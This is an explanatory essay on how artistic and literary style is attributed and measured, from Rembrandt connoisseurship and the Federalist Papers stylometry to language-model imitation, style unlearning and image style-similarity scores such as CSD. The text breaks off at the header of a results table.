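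The disagreement was partly about how much one artist can vary. The early volumes assumed that Rembrandt's manner developed logically, so an unusual picture was probably someone else's. Critics pointed to his etchings and drawings, where he sometimes changed style and technique within a single image. Closer study of a doubtful painting could not settle the matter alone, because each side judged the painting by how much variation it already allowed Rembrandt. A developer who wants to erase an artist's style must also decide first how much variation that style includes.

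Experts do agree about much of Rembrandt's work. They still unanimously accept 64 of the 101 paintings in the 1956 exhibition. But their judgments are not fully independent. The project left out 16 of the others only because Gerson had already rejected them, even though it aimed to improve on connoisseurs like him. By Schwartz's count, it removed only about ten of the 101 on its own authority.

### From "Rembrandt" to "after Rembrandt"

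Cataloguers grade attributions on a scale, rather than just writing "Rembrandt" or "not Rembrandt". The grades are roughly as follows, though museums and auction houses differ over the details.

| Label | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Autograph, or the artist's name alone | The artist painted it |
| Artist and workshop | The artist and assistants both worked on it |
| Workshop | Assistants or pupils painted it in the artist's studio |
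| School or circle | Someone under the artist's influence painted it, perhaps elsewhere |
| Follower | Someone working in the artist's manner painted it, not necessarily a pupil |
| Style or manner | Someone imitated the artist, often much later |
| After | Someone copied a known work by the artist |

These grades suit the way Rembrandt worked. The National Gallery of Art thinks that he probably had assistants paint costumes and even hands in some portraits, and that he almost certainly retouched his students' pictures. According to an inscription on one version of *Abraham's Sacrifice*, Rembrandt changed it and painted over it in 1636. He also signed some of his students' work. Nevertheless, in its first three volumes, the project accepted 146 paintings as Rembrandt's without finding a passage by an assistant in any of them.

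The grades are guesses about who painted a picture, where and when. They don't measure how similar it is to Rembrandt's work, so "after" doesn't mean the least similar. A copy "after" him may reproduce his composition almost exactly, and a good pupil's workshop picture may look more like a typical Rembrandt than one of Rembrandt's own experiments does. The label "style of Rembrandt" is for pictures that have his style but were painted by someone else.

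Experts cannot always tell what Rembrandt himself painted, partly because several people sometimes worked on one painting, and more expertise would not necessarily resolve this. The limits of his style are even less clear, because he taught it to other people. If the captions in a model's training data attribute *Man with the Golden Helmet* to Rembrandt, as scholars did for most of the twentieth century, the model learns "Rembrandt" partly from a painting that its own museum no longer attributes to him.

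### Evidence that is not style

Connoisseurs rarely rely on style alone. To attribute 24 paintings by Rembrandt and his workshop, the National Gallery of Art studied past ownership, old prints and sale catalogues. Its staff examined the paintings and signatures under a microscope, took X-rays and infrared photographs, and analysed the panels and canvases. Restorers cleaned most of the pictures. Some of the results changed an attribution, but for *Joseph Accused by Potiphar's Wife* the gallery still could not match the style and technique to any one member of the workshop.

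Experts use physical tests to answer narrow questions. Tree rings can show that a panel is too recent, and a pigment that did not exist in 1650 rules out a painting from that year. Such tests are good for detecting later forgeries but much less useful for detecting the work of a pupil, who could use the same panels and paints in the same room as Rembrandt. The results also need interpreting, as the Buckland Abbey X-ray showed.

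Provenance can settle who painted a picture when its style is inconclusive, but a false provenance can mislead people about the style. Wacker's story about the Russian aristocrat gave buyers a reason not to ask where the fake Van Goghs he sold had been.

A generated picture has no panel, pigment or past owners to investigate, so anyone who wants to say whether it is in Rembrandt's style can judge only from the image. Connoisseurs have disagreed most about such judgments.

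### Attribution by computer

A neural network can make the same comparisons without an expert choosing the details. Frank and Frank trained convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from labelled images, to recognise Rembrandt's portraits and Van Gogh's landscapes. This was difficult because such networks normally need thousands of examples and most accept only small images. Shrinking a painting to fit would blur the brushwork.

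They solved both problems by cutting high-resolution photographs into square tiles. One painting could supply hundreds of tiles, but many showed only dark background, so Frank and Frank kept the ones with enough visual variety. They measured this by entropy, which in its standard form is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of pixels with brightness $k$. A uniformly black tile has an entropy of 0, and a tile divided equally among four shades has an entropy of 2. Frank and Frank discarded every tile with a lower entropy than the whole painting. The network gave each remaining tile a probability of being by the artist, and the average over the tiles decided the case. An average of 0.5 or more counted as a yes.

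For Van Gogh, they trained the network on 58 of his landscapes and 58 by other painters, including Monet, Gauguin and Cuno Amiet, a Swiss admirer who once made a well-known copy of a Van Gogh. They then tested it on 27 more Van Goghs and 24 landscapes by the same other painters. The network classified 88 per cent correctly with tiles of 100 by 100 pixels and 90 per cent with tiles of 150 by 150, but its accuracy fell steadily as the tiles got larger than that.

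Combining the two best tile sizes raised accuracy from 90 to 94 per cent, a gain of only two paintings out of 51. Frank and Frank seem to have chosen the weights for the combination using the test paintings. The 90 per cent figure is more reliable, although they picked the best tile size in the same way. Answering "Van Gogh" every time would have scored 53 per cent.

The Rembrandt network classified all 24 test paintings correctly, but at a different scale. It did best with tiles about the size of a face, each covering 3 or 4 per cent of a typical portrait. With tiles so small that they showed only brushstrokes, it did little better than guessing.

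Frank and Frank also tested the network on six paintings whose attribution to Rembrandt had changed, and its classifications matched current scholarly opinion on five. The exception was *Man with the Golden Helmet*, which it classified as a Rembrandt with a probability of 0.85. For four of the six, the paper reports a second set of probabilities without explaining the difference. *The Polish Rider* scores 0.57 in one set, barely enough to count as a Rembrandt, and 0.92 in the other.

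The network cannot settle disagreements between scholars impartially, because it was trained on their decisions. Its examples of "not Rembrandt" included pictures that scholars had once accepted and later downgraded. It gave *The Auctioneer*, a portrait in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, a probability of only 0.29 of being a Rembrandt. Artnet News' *70 New Rembrandt Paintings Discovered* reports that van de Wetering attributes this painting to Rembrandt, but that the museum's curator Walter Liedtke said the consensus had been against the attribution for 30 years. The network's result matches that consensus, but the match may partly reflect its training examples.

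In the portrait of the preacher Johannes Wtenbogaert, the network classified the face as Rembrandt's but strongly rejected the topmost hand. This fits Van de Wetering's view that an assistant painted the hands. Frank and Frank are cautious about such results, because restoration, a retouched photograph or an unusual passage by Rembrandt himself could also lead to a rejection.

### The hand and the look

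Most people recognise a Van Gogh by its swirling sky, strong colours and cypress trees. Frank and Frank's network was most accurate when given only small patches of paint, and less accurate when given more of the composition. They suggest that other artists could imitate Van Gogh's compositions but not his brushwork, though they cannot tell which features the network used.

Two of their extra tests separate who painted a picture from how it looks, though two paintings prove little. John Myatt, a well-known forger, painted a church at Auvers in 2017 that has much of Van Gogh's look, and the network gave it a score of 0.29. *Three Pairs of Shoes*, which Van Gogh did paint, scored only 0.54, probably because it looks so unlike the landscapes in the training set.

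Viewers and a network like this one could also disagree about generated pictures. Suppose a developer used the network to check whether a model could still imitate Van Gogh. A picture with a convincing sky but the wrong brushwork might fail the test before the developer had erased anything, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model had never learned the style. An edit could also remove the skies and cypresses but leave the brushwork. Viewers would then think the style was gone, while the network would still attribute the pictures to Van Gogh. Frank and Frank did not test generated pictures, so how often either would happen is unknown.

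McKernan's objection is about the look, so an erasure that spoiled only the fingernails would not address it. Attribution gives such details priority over the look, because Morelli chose the ones that admirers and copyists overlook.

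## What has stylometry found about writers' styles?

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and people mostly use it to decide who wrote a text. Morelli compared ear lobes because he thought painters drew them almost unconsciously. Stylometrists look for similar habits in writing, mainly in function words, which are small grammatical words such as "of", "to", "by" and "the".

Writers need function words whatever the subject, so how often these words appear changes less from topic to topic than how often a word like "war" does. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that function words can reflect how a writer habitually builds sentences and links clauses. According to *Z-Scores for Stylometry*, a teaching guide, writers use them unconsciously and find them hard to control.

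Function words are also common, which makes their rates easier to estimate. A writer who uses "upon" three times per thousand words should use it about six times in a 2,000-word essay, but chance will often move that number by two or three. If the same writer uses "to" 40 times per thousand words, the essay should contain about 80, give or take nine, which is a much smaller error in proportion.

### The Federalist Papers

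In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians long disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them. Both men were slow to claim their essays, probably because some of the arguments contradicted positions they took later.

*Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) tried to determine whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers by counting words. Mosteller had tried sentence length in 1941, but it couldn't distinguish the two men because Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. Both wrote in the elaborate manner of the *Spectator*, an English periodical, so the statisticians had to find each man's individual style within a shared one.

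They started with 165 candidate words and kept 30. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in 6,000. To combine the words, they used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising odds in the light of evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{Madison}\mid x)}{P(\text{Hamilton}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{Madison})}{P(\text{Hamilton})}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{Madison})}{P(x\mid\text{Hamilton})}$$

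Here $x$ is the number of times a word occurs in the disputed essay. Mosteller and Wallace give a simplified example in which Hamilton uses "also" once in 4,000 words and Madison once in 2,000. Suppose a 2,000-word essay contains it four times. If the word occurs at random at each author's usual rate, the probability of four occurrences is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did. A reader who began with even odds should now favour Madison by about 10 to 1. Each additional word tested multiplies the odds by its own ratio, so thirty words that each provide modest evidence can together provide strong evidence.

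In the real calculation, Mosteller and Wallace also had to allow for an author using a word more in one essay than in another, because ignoring this made the odds far too large. They then reduced the odds further, partly because the words are not fully independent of one another.

They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 essays. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 in Madison's favor, and next weakest for No. 56, with odds of 800 to 1. They did not take the largest odds literally, since no formula allows for a blunder in the counting or for one man heavily rewriting the other's draft.

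A simpler version of the method correctly separated 48 essays by the two men that had not been used to choose the words, but it put No. 55 slightly on Hamilton's side. The stylometrist David Hoover reports in an online discussion, *Question on sample size* (Evans, 2018), that his own tests also almost always attribute No. 55 to Hamilton. The 80 to 1 figure therefore depends a good deal on the choice of words and method.

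Mosteller and Wallace were surprised by how much of the evidence came from the dullest words. A group of eight ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") did more to distinguish the authors than "upon" did. Removing every "upon" from Hamilton's essays would have left most of the evidence in place.

### Burrows's Delta

Mosteller and Wallace built their method around only two candidates. In 2002 John Burrows proposed Delta, a simpler measure that compares a text with any number of authors and is still a standard tool. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* describes a version that uses 150 words, and *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives the usual range as 50 to 500.

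The program first finds the most frequent words in a reference collection. For each word it computes a z-score, which measures how far a text's rate is from the average for the collection, in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the typical spread of the rates). Delta is the average difference between the z-scores of the disputed text $T$ and those of a candidate author $A$:

$$\Delta(T,A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|z_i(T)-z_i(A)\big|,\qquad z_i(X)=\frac{f_i(X)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

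where $f_i(X)$ is the rate of word $i$ in $X$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its average and standard deviation in the collection. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the likeliest author.

Here is an invented example with three words and two candidates. The rates are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Author A | Author B | Disputed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
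| the | 60 | 8 | 68 (+1.0) | 56 (−0.5) | 60 (0.0) |
| of | 32 | 4 | 34 (+0.5) | 30 (−0.5) | 36 (+1.0) |
| to | 28 | 4 | 24 (−1.0) | 32 (+1.0) | 26 (−0.5) |

For author A the differences are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, so Delta is 0.67. For author B they are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so Delta is 1.17. The text is closer to A overall, although its frequency of "the" is closer to B's. Dividing by the standard deviation stops the most common word from dominating, so a gap of eight in "the" counts the same as a gap of four in "of".

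Delta always ranks one candidate closest, even if neither wrote the text. The study of Luke turns the distances into probabilities that add up to one across the candidates, so no probability is left for an author who isn't on the list. With the constant it uses, the three words above would give author A a probability of more than 99.99 per cent. A developer who used Delta to check a model's imitations would have the same problem, because whether an imitation is ranked closest to Dickens depends on which other authors are on the list.

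### How length, topic and genre limit the tests

*Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) reports that authorship attribution is broadly solved when there is a fixed list of candidates and plenty of writing by each. It is harder when the author may not be on the list, when the text is very short, or when the known writings are in another genre.

Stylometrists disagree about how long a sample must be to identify its author. *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* lowers an earlier estimate of about 5,000 words to less than 2,000, but only for texts with a clear authorial signal. A few novels were misattributed at every sample length. Nobody can predict which texts will have this problem, so it goes unnoticed when the author is unknown. Hoover reports good results with 500 words or even fewer.

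Mosteller and Wallace found that words that depend on the topic lost more of their power to separate the two authors in new essays than common function words did. One group of more meaningful words, including "innovation", "vigor" and "voice", separated the authors by 2.7 standard deviations in the essays used to choose them, but by only 0.9 in new essays. For common function words, the separation fell from 3.5 to 2.5. Some decline was inevitable, because Mosteller and Wallace had picked the words for doing well on the first set of essays.

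Even function words are not entirely reliable markers of an author's style. Mosteller and Wallace found pronouns and auxiliary verbs risky, and a first-person novel uses "I" more than a third-person one. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) therefore removes pronouns before computing Delta, as well as words that are missing from too many of the texts.

The effect of genre is harder to measure, because researchers need the same people writing in several genres. The Federalist method worked on essays about various subjects written over a quarter of a century, but they were all political prose. Stylometry would be a poor way to check whether a chatbot's limerick matches the style of Dickens, because a limerick is very short and its genre is far from his novels.

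### Can people disguise or imitate a style?

Mosteller and Wallace considered whether Hamilton might have written the disputed essays and Madison revised them until they looked like his own. Restoring one "upon" that was in the newspaper version of No. 58 but not in a later edition cuts the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16, but the odds were so large that this hardly mattered. Madison would have had to make enormous revisions to bring all the word rates into line with his usual ones.

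This argument applies to someone who revises by ear. A writer who knew which 30 words a program counted could change those words deliberately, and software could help.

The *Wizard of Oz* books show how much of a writer's own habit survives in somebody else's series. The fifteenth book first appeared as the work of L. Frank Baum, but scholars now attribute it to Ruth Plumly Thompson. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, tested this with small language models. They trained a separate model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors, then measured how well each model predicted a book it had not seen:

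$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that come next. Training stopped at a loss of 3.0, when the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words or parts of words. In all ten runs for each author, the model trained on that author's own books had the lowest loss, so the method identified every author correctly.

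Baum and Thompson were relatively similar, but the models still distinguished them. Thompson's model predicted the fifteenth Oz book better than Baum's did. Each author's model also did better on that author's non-Oz book, which suggests that the models had learned more than the names and places of Oz. Thompson may not have tried to copy Baum's sentences, though, so these results don't show whether the models could distinguish an author from a determined imitator.

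### How well do language models imitate authors?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of authors' styles by people and by AI models. Writers from leading US creative-writing programmes produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same task. Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, without being told which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style. Twenty-eight of the readers had trained as writers, and 516 were college-educated members of the public.

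At first the models worked only from instructions and sample passages. The trained readers chose the AI passage over the human imitation in a little under 30 per cent of comparisons, while the general readers were almost evenly divided.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning they trained it further, on the complete works of 30 of the authors separately. The trained readers now chose the AI passage about 74 per cent of the time and the general readers about 80 per cent. For 29 of the 30 authors, readers chose the AI passage more often than the human one. The median cost per author was $81, including the cost of generating 100,000 words. Authors with more published work were no easier to imitate.

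Readers were comparing two imitations, so the result does not show that they would mistake the AI's passage for real Atwood. The general readers also agreed very little with one another. Still, the result is strong evidence that a model can learn a recognisable literary style from an author's books.

One reason for the improvement is that language models have recognisable habits, such as overusing clichés. An AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the passages produced by prompting alone but only 3 per cent of those from the fine-tuned models. *Beyond the surface* (2025) similarly found that GPT-4o's imitations of Hemingway and Mary Shelley captured some surface features but still resembled its ordinary prose, even when the prompt included examples. By contrast, in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues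 (2025) fine-tuned models to write sentences like those of Dickens, Austen and three other novelists. A classifier trained on genuine sentences found the novelists' distinctive patterns in the results.

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 ordinary writers of news, emails, forum posts and blogs. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and asked it to write that text in the person's style. A classifier trained to recognise the writers then picked the five people most likely to have written each result. The figures below show how often the right person was among those five for Gemma 3, a Google model. For comparison, the researchers also gave Gemma 3 the summary without any samples.

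| Type of writing | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 93% | 86% |
| Email | 62% | 27% |
| Forum posts | 31% | 19% |
| Blogs | 39% | 19% |

For news, the classifier recognised the right journalist 86 per cent of the time even when the model had seen none of that journalist's writing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to topic, since journalists tend to cover different subjects. A high attribution score can therefore mean that the model followed the summary, so the gain from adding writing samples is a better measure of style. That gain was 7 percentage points for news and 35 for email.

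A second program predicted whether the imitation and the original had the same author. When the models had five samples, it predicted a match for more than 94 per cent of the news stories but for only 17 to 21 per cent of the blog posts. Giving the models up to ten samples made little difference. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

### Has anyone erased an author's style from a language model?

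*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) is the best-known early attempt to make a language model forget an author's books. The researchers trained a copy of Meta's Llama 2 further on the books to find the words that depended most on them. They then replaced the books' distinctive expressions with generic ones and trained the original model to predict the replacements. After about an hour on one graphics processor, the model could no longer recall the books' content, and its scores on general tests barely changed. Forgetting that content is different from erasing J. K. Rowling's style, which she could use to write about anything.

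Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, came closer by measuring style after unlearning. They note that the usual tests of unlearning check for copied text but not style. To teach a small model the styles, they first fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on about 500 passages by eleven Dutch writers from before 1900, in modern Dutch and English translations. They then tried to make it unlearn roughly 130 of the passages, including all those by some of the writers. Their method, negative preference optimisation, lowers the probability of the unwanted passages and penalises changes to the model's behaviour on the others.

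Another language model, GPT-5-nano, compared the outputs with the original passages and scored their similarity in style from 0 to 1. The averages for the two languages fell roughly in these ranges:

| Passages | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| To forget | 0.08–0.18 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.25–0.35 |
| To keep | 0.23–0.30 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.83–0.86 |

Unlearning greatly reduced the similarity to the unwanted passages but did not return it to its starting level. It also reduced the similarity to passages from other works that the model was supposed to keep.

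It is hard to tell how much of this was style. After fine-tuning, the model recited the passages almost word for word, and when any model stops reciting a passage, its output will resemble that passage less. The test did not measure whether the model could still write about a new subject in the author's manner. AI models had also produced the translations, and the rates of function words in a translation depend partly on the translator. Finally, Scharrenberg and Sun added the styles with an adapter, so they could have restored the original model by deleting the adapter. That is impossible when the books were part of a model's original training data.

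### What would an edit have to change?

If a model had learned Hamilton's signature, a developer could not erase it by deleting words. The signature lies in how often common words such as "to" and "by" occur, and a model that could not write those words would be useless. The developer would have to change the rates of many words at once when the model imitated Hamilton and leave them unchanged otherwise. That may be feasible for prompts that mention Hamilton, but it is a much less definite target than the name of a character in a novel.

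Content words also carry part of an author's signature. Stropkay and colleagues repeated their experiment after replacing every content word with the same marker, and the models still learned reliable patterns for five of the eight authors. When they hid the function words instead, the number was six, and with only the parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) it was three. Either kind of word alone worked less well than the full text. An edit aimed at one kind could therefore leave enough of the other to identify some authors.

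A program's result and a reader's judgement could differ on whether the style was gone, as with Van Gogh's brushwork. Delta would no longer match a text to Hamilton if the rates of its common words moved far enough towards the average, but a reader might still recognise him by his arguments and favourite images.

Users can also get an imitation by pasting some of the author's writing into the prompt. Wang and colleagues' email results show that five samples can make a large difference even for people who are not famous. Blocking this would interfere with a general ability, because predicting the next word well includes picking up the habits of whoever wrote the words before it. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) identified authors from the probabilities that ordinary language models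 give to words, without training the models for the task, and larger models did it better. A model that could pick up the habits of every writer except one would first need some way of recognising that writer.

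## How well can a computer score whether an image is in an artist's style?

Delta can compare two texts because they are already divided into words, but a program has to turn a picture into numbers some other way. Researchers testing an erasure method generate thousands of pictures, too many for people to judge one by one, so they use a score to decide whether an artist's style is still there. If the score doesn't separate the artist's work from that of similar artists, nobody can check an erasure on that scale, even if a connoisseur could judge individual pictures.

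### The Gram matrix

The oldest of these scores comes from neural style transfer, a method for redrawing a photograph in the manner of a painting. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, ran paintings through a network that had learned to recognise objects. Each layer of such a network applies a set of filters, and each filter gives a number for how strongly it responds at each position in the picture. One might respond to blue, another to curved lines. The Gram matrix records which filters respond in the same places:

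$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. In a picture with only four positions, the blue filter might give 1, 1, 0, 0. If the curve filter also gives 1, 1, 0, 0, their entry in the matrix is 2, because the blue areas are the curved ones. If the curve filter instead gives 0, 0, 1, 1, the entry is 0, because the picture contains blue areas and curves but no blue curves. To compare two pictures, the program adds up the squared differences between their matrices over several layers.

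Swapping the two halves of the picture would leave both results unchanged, because the sum doesn't depend on the order of the positions. The Gram matrix therefore keeps colour, texture and small local shapes, but loses the overall arrangement of the scene. For a Corot painting, it would keep much of the colour and texture but lose the composition, which may matter just as much to his style.

Gatys and colleagues could combine the content of a photograph with the style of a painting and adjust the emphasis on each. But they acknowledged that content and style can't be completely separated, because usually no image perfectly matches both the photograph's content and the painting's style.

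### CLIP, LPIPS and style classifiers

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A researcher can compare a generated picture with an artist's real works, or with a phrase such as "Artwork from Kelly McKernan". But captions mostly describe a picture's subject, so CLIP similarity depends a lot on the subject.

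LPIPS, another common measure, estimates how different two versions of a picture look. It often appears in the same tables as style scores, but researchers use it to measure how much of a photograph's content remains after restyling.

A style classifier chooses from a fixed list of artists. The tool in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* trains one on 372 artists plus the artist who is worried about imitation. It first tests the classifier on works by that artist that were left out of training, to see how recognisable the artist is, and then on generated pictures.

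Classifiers that identify general styles can partly depend on recognising individual painters. *Style or Signature* (2026) tested this on 320 works by 32 artists. When the classifier had seen no other works by the same painter, its accuracy fell by 20 percentage points for Surrealism and 4 for Impressionism. The difference between the two movements is only a rough indication, because one painter can shift a movement's figure by up to 12.5 points.

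### The 70-artist test

CLIP provided the first broad evidence that Stable Diffusion could imitate living artists. In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) chose 70 living artists who published or sold their work and had more than 100 images each in the training data. They generated pictures from each artist's name with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used CLIP to match each picture to one of the 70 artists or one of three general labels, such as "Digital Artwork".

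CLIP matched 81.0 per cent of the pictures to the right artist. With 70 randomly generated names in place of the artists' names, it matched 8.6 per cent, and guessing would match 1.4 per cent. The result was almost the same for the 250 artists with the most images in the training data.

This shows that the names had strong and distinct effects, but not that the effects were all stylistic, since a name that always produced pictures of dragons would also be easy to match. The test was not independent of the model either, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder.

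Casper and colleagues also compared one real work by each artist with the imitations. For 63 of the 70 artists, the real work was significantly closer to imitations of that artist than to imitations of the others. But when they assigned the real works to artists at random, about 16 of the 70 still passed, far more than a sound test should allow. This is probably because ten imitations of one artist resemble one another, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

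### The Contrastive Style Descriptor

Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, retrained CLIP's image network to respond to style. The result, the Contrastive Style Descriptor or CSD, is now a very common style score. They collected 511,921 images whose captions mentioned at least one of 3,840 artists, movements and media, and used these as tags. For two images $i$ and $j$ that share a tag, training tries, in essence, to make this quantity small:

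$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two images, $k$ runs over the other images that the network processes at the same time, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Suppose there are only two other images, one that shares a tag with the first image and one that doesn't. If both have a similarity of 0.5 to the first, the quantity is 0.69. If the matching image's similarity rises to 0.6 and the other's falls to 0.4, the quantity drops to 0.13.

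The network also had to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image. Somepalli and colleagues made the copies only by flipping, rotating and resizing the image. They left out the usual colour changes and blurring, which teach a network to ignore style.

Another test used paintings by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online collection. For each painting, each method found the most similar one in the rest of the collection. The two were by the same artist 65 per cent of the time with CSD, 59 per cent with CLIP and 26 per cent with Gram matrices. Guessing would succeed about once in 1,100 attempts. When CSD was wrong, it usually picked an artist from the same movement. For example, it often confused Monet with Gustave Loiseau and Alfred Sisley, and Picasso with Georges Braque.

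For each of 96 artists, Somepalli and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the artist's works and scored pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 by their similarity to that average. After looking through the results, they suggested that a score below 0.5 indicates that the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. They offered these thresholds as a hypothesis and did not test them.

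Images generated with Greg Rutkowski's name in the prompt scored low for his style. His name had already stopped producing that style in Stable Diffusion 2.0. The low score has been linked to reports that Stability AI had removed his work from the training data, but this cannot be confirmed from the score. All the prompts used his name, so the model may still be able to produce his style without linking it to his name.

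### The discrimination gap

A high CSD score is evidence of Levitan's style only if Levitan's own paintings score higher with one another than with other people's. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested this on 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists. His discrimination gap for an artist $k$ is

$$g_k=\mu_{kk}-\max_{j\neq k}\mu_{kj}$$

where $\mu_{kk}$ is the median similarity between two different works by the artist, and $\mu_{kj}$ is the median similarity between a work by the artist and a work by artist $j$. The second term uses whichever other artist comes closest.

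Isaac Levitan and Ivan Shishkin both painted Russian landscapes in the nineteenth century, with many of the same birches, pines and low horizons. Levitan's colours are softer and his handling looser, while Shishkin painted plants in precise botanical detail. The median CSD similarity is 0.289 between two Levitans and 0.319 between a Levitan and a Shishkin. Levitan's gap is therefore 0.289 − 0.319 = −0.030, which means that a typical Shishkin scores as more similar to a Levitan than another Levitan does.

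The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists. Another 18 had a gap between 0 and 0.05, and only 12 reached 0.15. For the 20 with negative gaps, two works by the same artist scored as more similar than one of those works and a work by the closest rival only 47 per cent of the time, which is about chance. With so few works per artist, sampling error could explain all but three of the negative gaps, so the overall rate is more reliable than the list of artists.

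Frochte cautions that a negative gap is not in itself an error. Two painters of one school can look very similar to people too, so the score may correctly group them. It is a mistake, however, to treat a high score as evidence of one particular artist.

The medians also suggest that no single threshold can suit every artist. Goya's works in this collection, all etchings, have a median similarity of 0.745. Comparing a picture with an artist's average gives higher scores than comparing it with single works. If the average is rescaled to length one, the typical score for a large set is roughly the square root of the typical similarity between two works. That gives about 0.86 for a real Goya but only 0.54 for a real Levitan, so by the suggested thresholds Levitan's style would be barely detectable in his own paintings.

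*How Well Is My Artwork Protected* (2026) tests ways of preventing imitation. It rescales the scores for each artwork to put different artworks on one scale. Zero means the model imitates the work as well as it would without protection, and one means it does no better than a model that was never trained on the work. People then look at examples to find the score at which about half, or about 80 per cent, of the pictures have lost the style or become unusable. The rescaling doesn't show whose style the original score was measuring.

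### Why the failure rates differ between collections

Frochte also calculated the gap for two larger public collections. It was negative for 19 of 128 artists in WikiArt (14.8 per cent) and 646 of 1,639 in ArtBench-10 (39.4 per cent). Adding an artist to a collection can give Levitan a closer rival but never removes one, so the number of negative gaps can only grow as a collection does. The higher share in ArtBench-10 therefore doesn't mean that its artists are harder to tell apart.

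Using fewer works per artist also raises the rate, because each median becomes less certain and the formula takes the largest of many uncertain numbers. With 89 artists and ten works each, the rates were 25.4 per cent for Frochte's collection, 27.5 per cent for WikiArt and 19.4 per cent for ArtBench-10. Among the earlier evaluations he reviewed that reported how many reference works they used, none used more than ten.

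The score is also less reliable when the rival artists belong to the same movement. When Frochte drew 128 ArtBench artists from a single movement, 25.9 per cent had a negative gap, compared with 13.6 per cent when he drew them from ten movements. A researcher who tests one Impressionist, one Cubist and one Surrealist will therefore overestimate how reliable the score is.

### Three causes, two of them repairable

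Some artists' works lie very close together in CSD's embeddings, and such a compact group tends to be fairly similar to everyone else's work too. Frochte corrects for this with a formula from machine translation called CSLS:

$$\text{CSLS}(x,A)=2s(x,A)-r(x)-\bar r(A)$$

Here $s(x,A)$ is the average similarity between the picture $x$ and the artist's works, $r(x)$ is the picture's average similarity to its 15 nearest neighbours, and $\bar r(A)$ is the same quantity averaged over the artist's works. In an invented example, a picture has $r(x)=0.45$. Its similarity is 0.50 to an artist whose works are much alike ($\bar r=0.75$) and 0.40 to an artist whose works are more varied ($\bar r=0.45$). The corrected scores are −0.20 and −0.10, so the more varied artist now ranks first.

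When Frochte compared pictures with an artist's whole set of works, 12 of the 89 artists had negative gaps before the correction and four after it. Levitan's gap became positive, but only by 0.001, and Frochte advises treating such narrow results as failures.

Differences in technique are another cause. Two works by the same artist had an average similarity of 0.496 if they were in the same technique, such as oil or watercolour, and 0.366 if they were not. The works of an artist who used several techniques can therefore score as less similar to each other. Among 67 artists with at least ten paintings, 15 had a negative gap when Frochte used all their works, and 9 did when he used only their paintings.

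Matching the subjects too made the results worse. When he used only portraits from WikiArt, the number of negative gaps among 99 artists rose from 10 to 17. Painters differ partly in what they choose to paint, as Corot's skies suggested, so matching their subjects makes them look more alike.

The third cause is that the styles of artists in the same tradition really do overlap, which neither repair solves. Frochte suggests that CSD's training may contribute, because it pulls together works that share a tag, such as those of two Impressionists. That can't be the whole explanation, since the overlap also appeared in three other networks, including CLIP, that had no style tags.

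### Do generated pictures have the same problem?

Frochte next had four image generators imitate eight artists, four with clearly positive gaps and four with negative ones. Each prompt named the artist and described the technique and subject of a real work. For each generated image, he found which of the 89 artists had works most similar to it on average. The table shows how often this was the artist named in the prompt.

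| Artist | Gap | Real works | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
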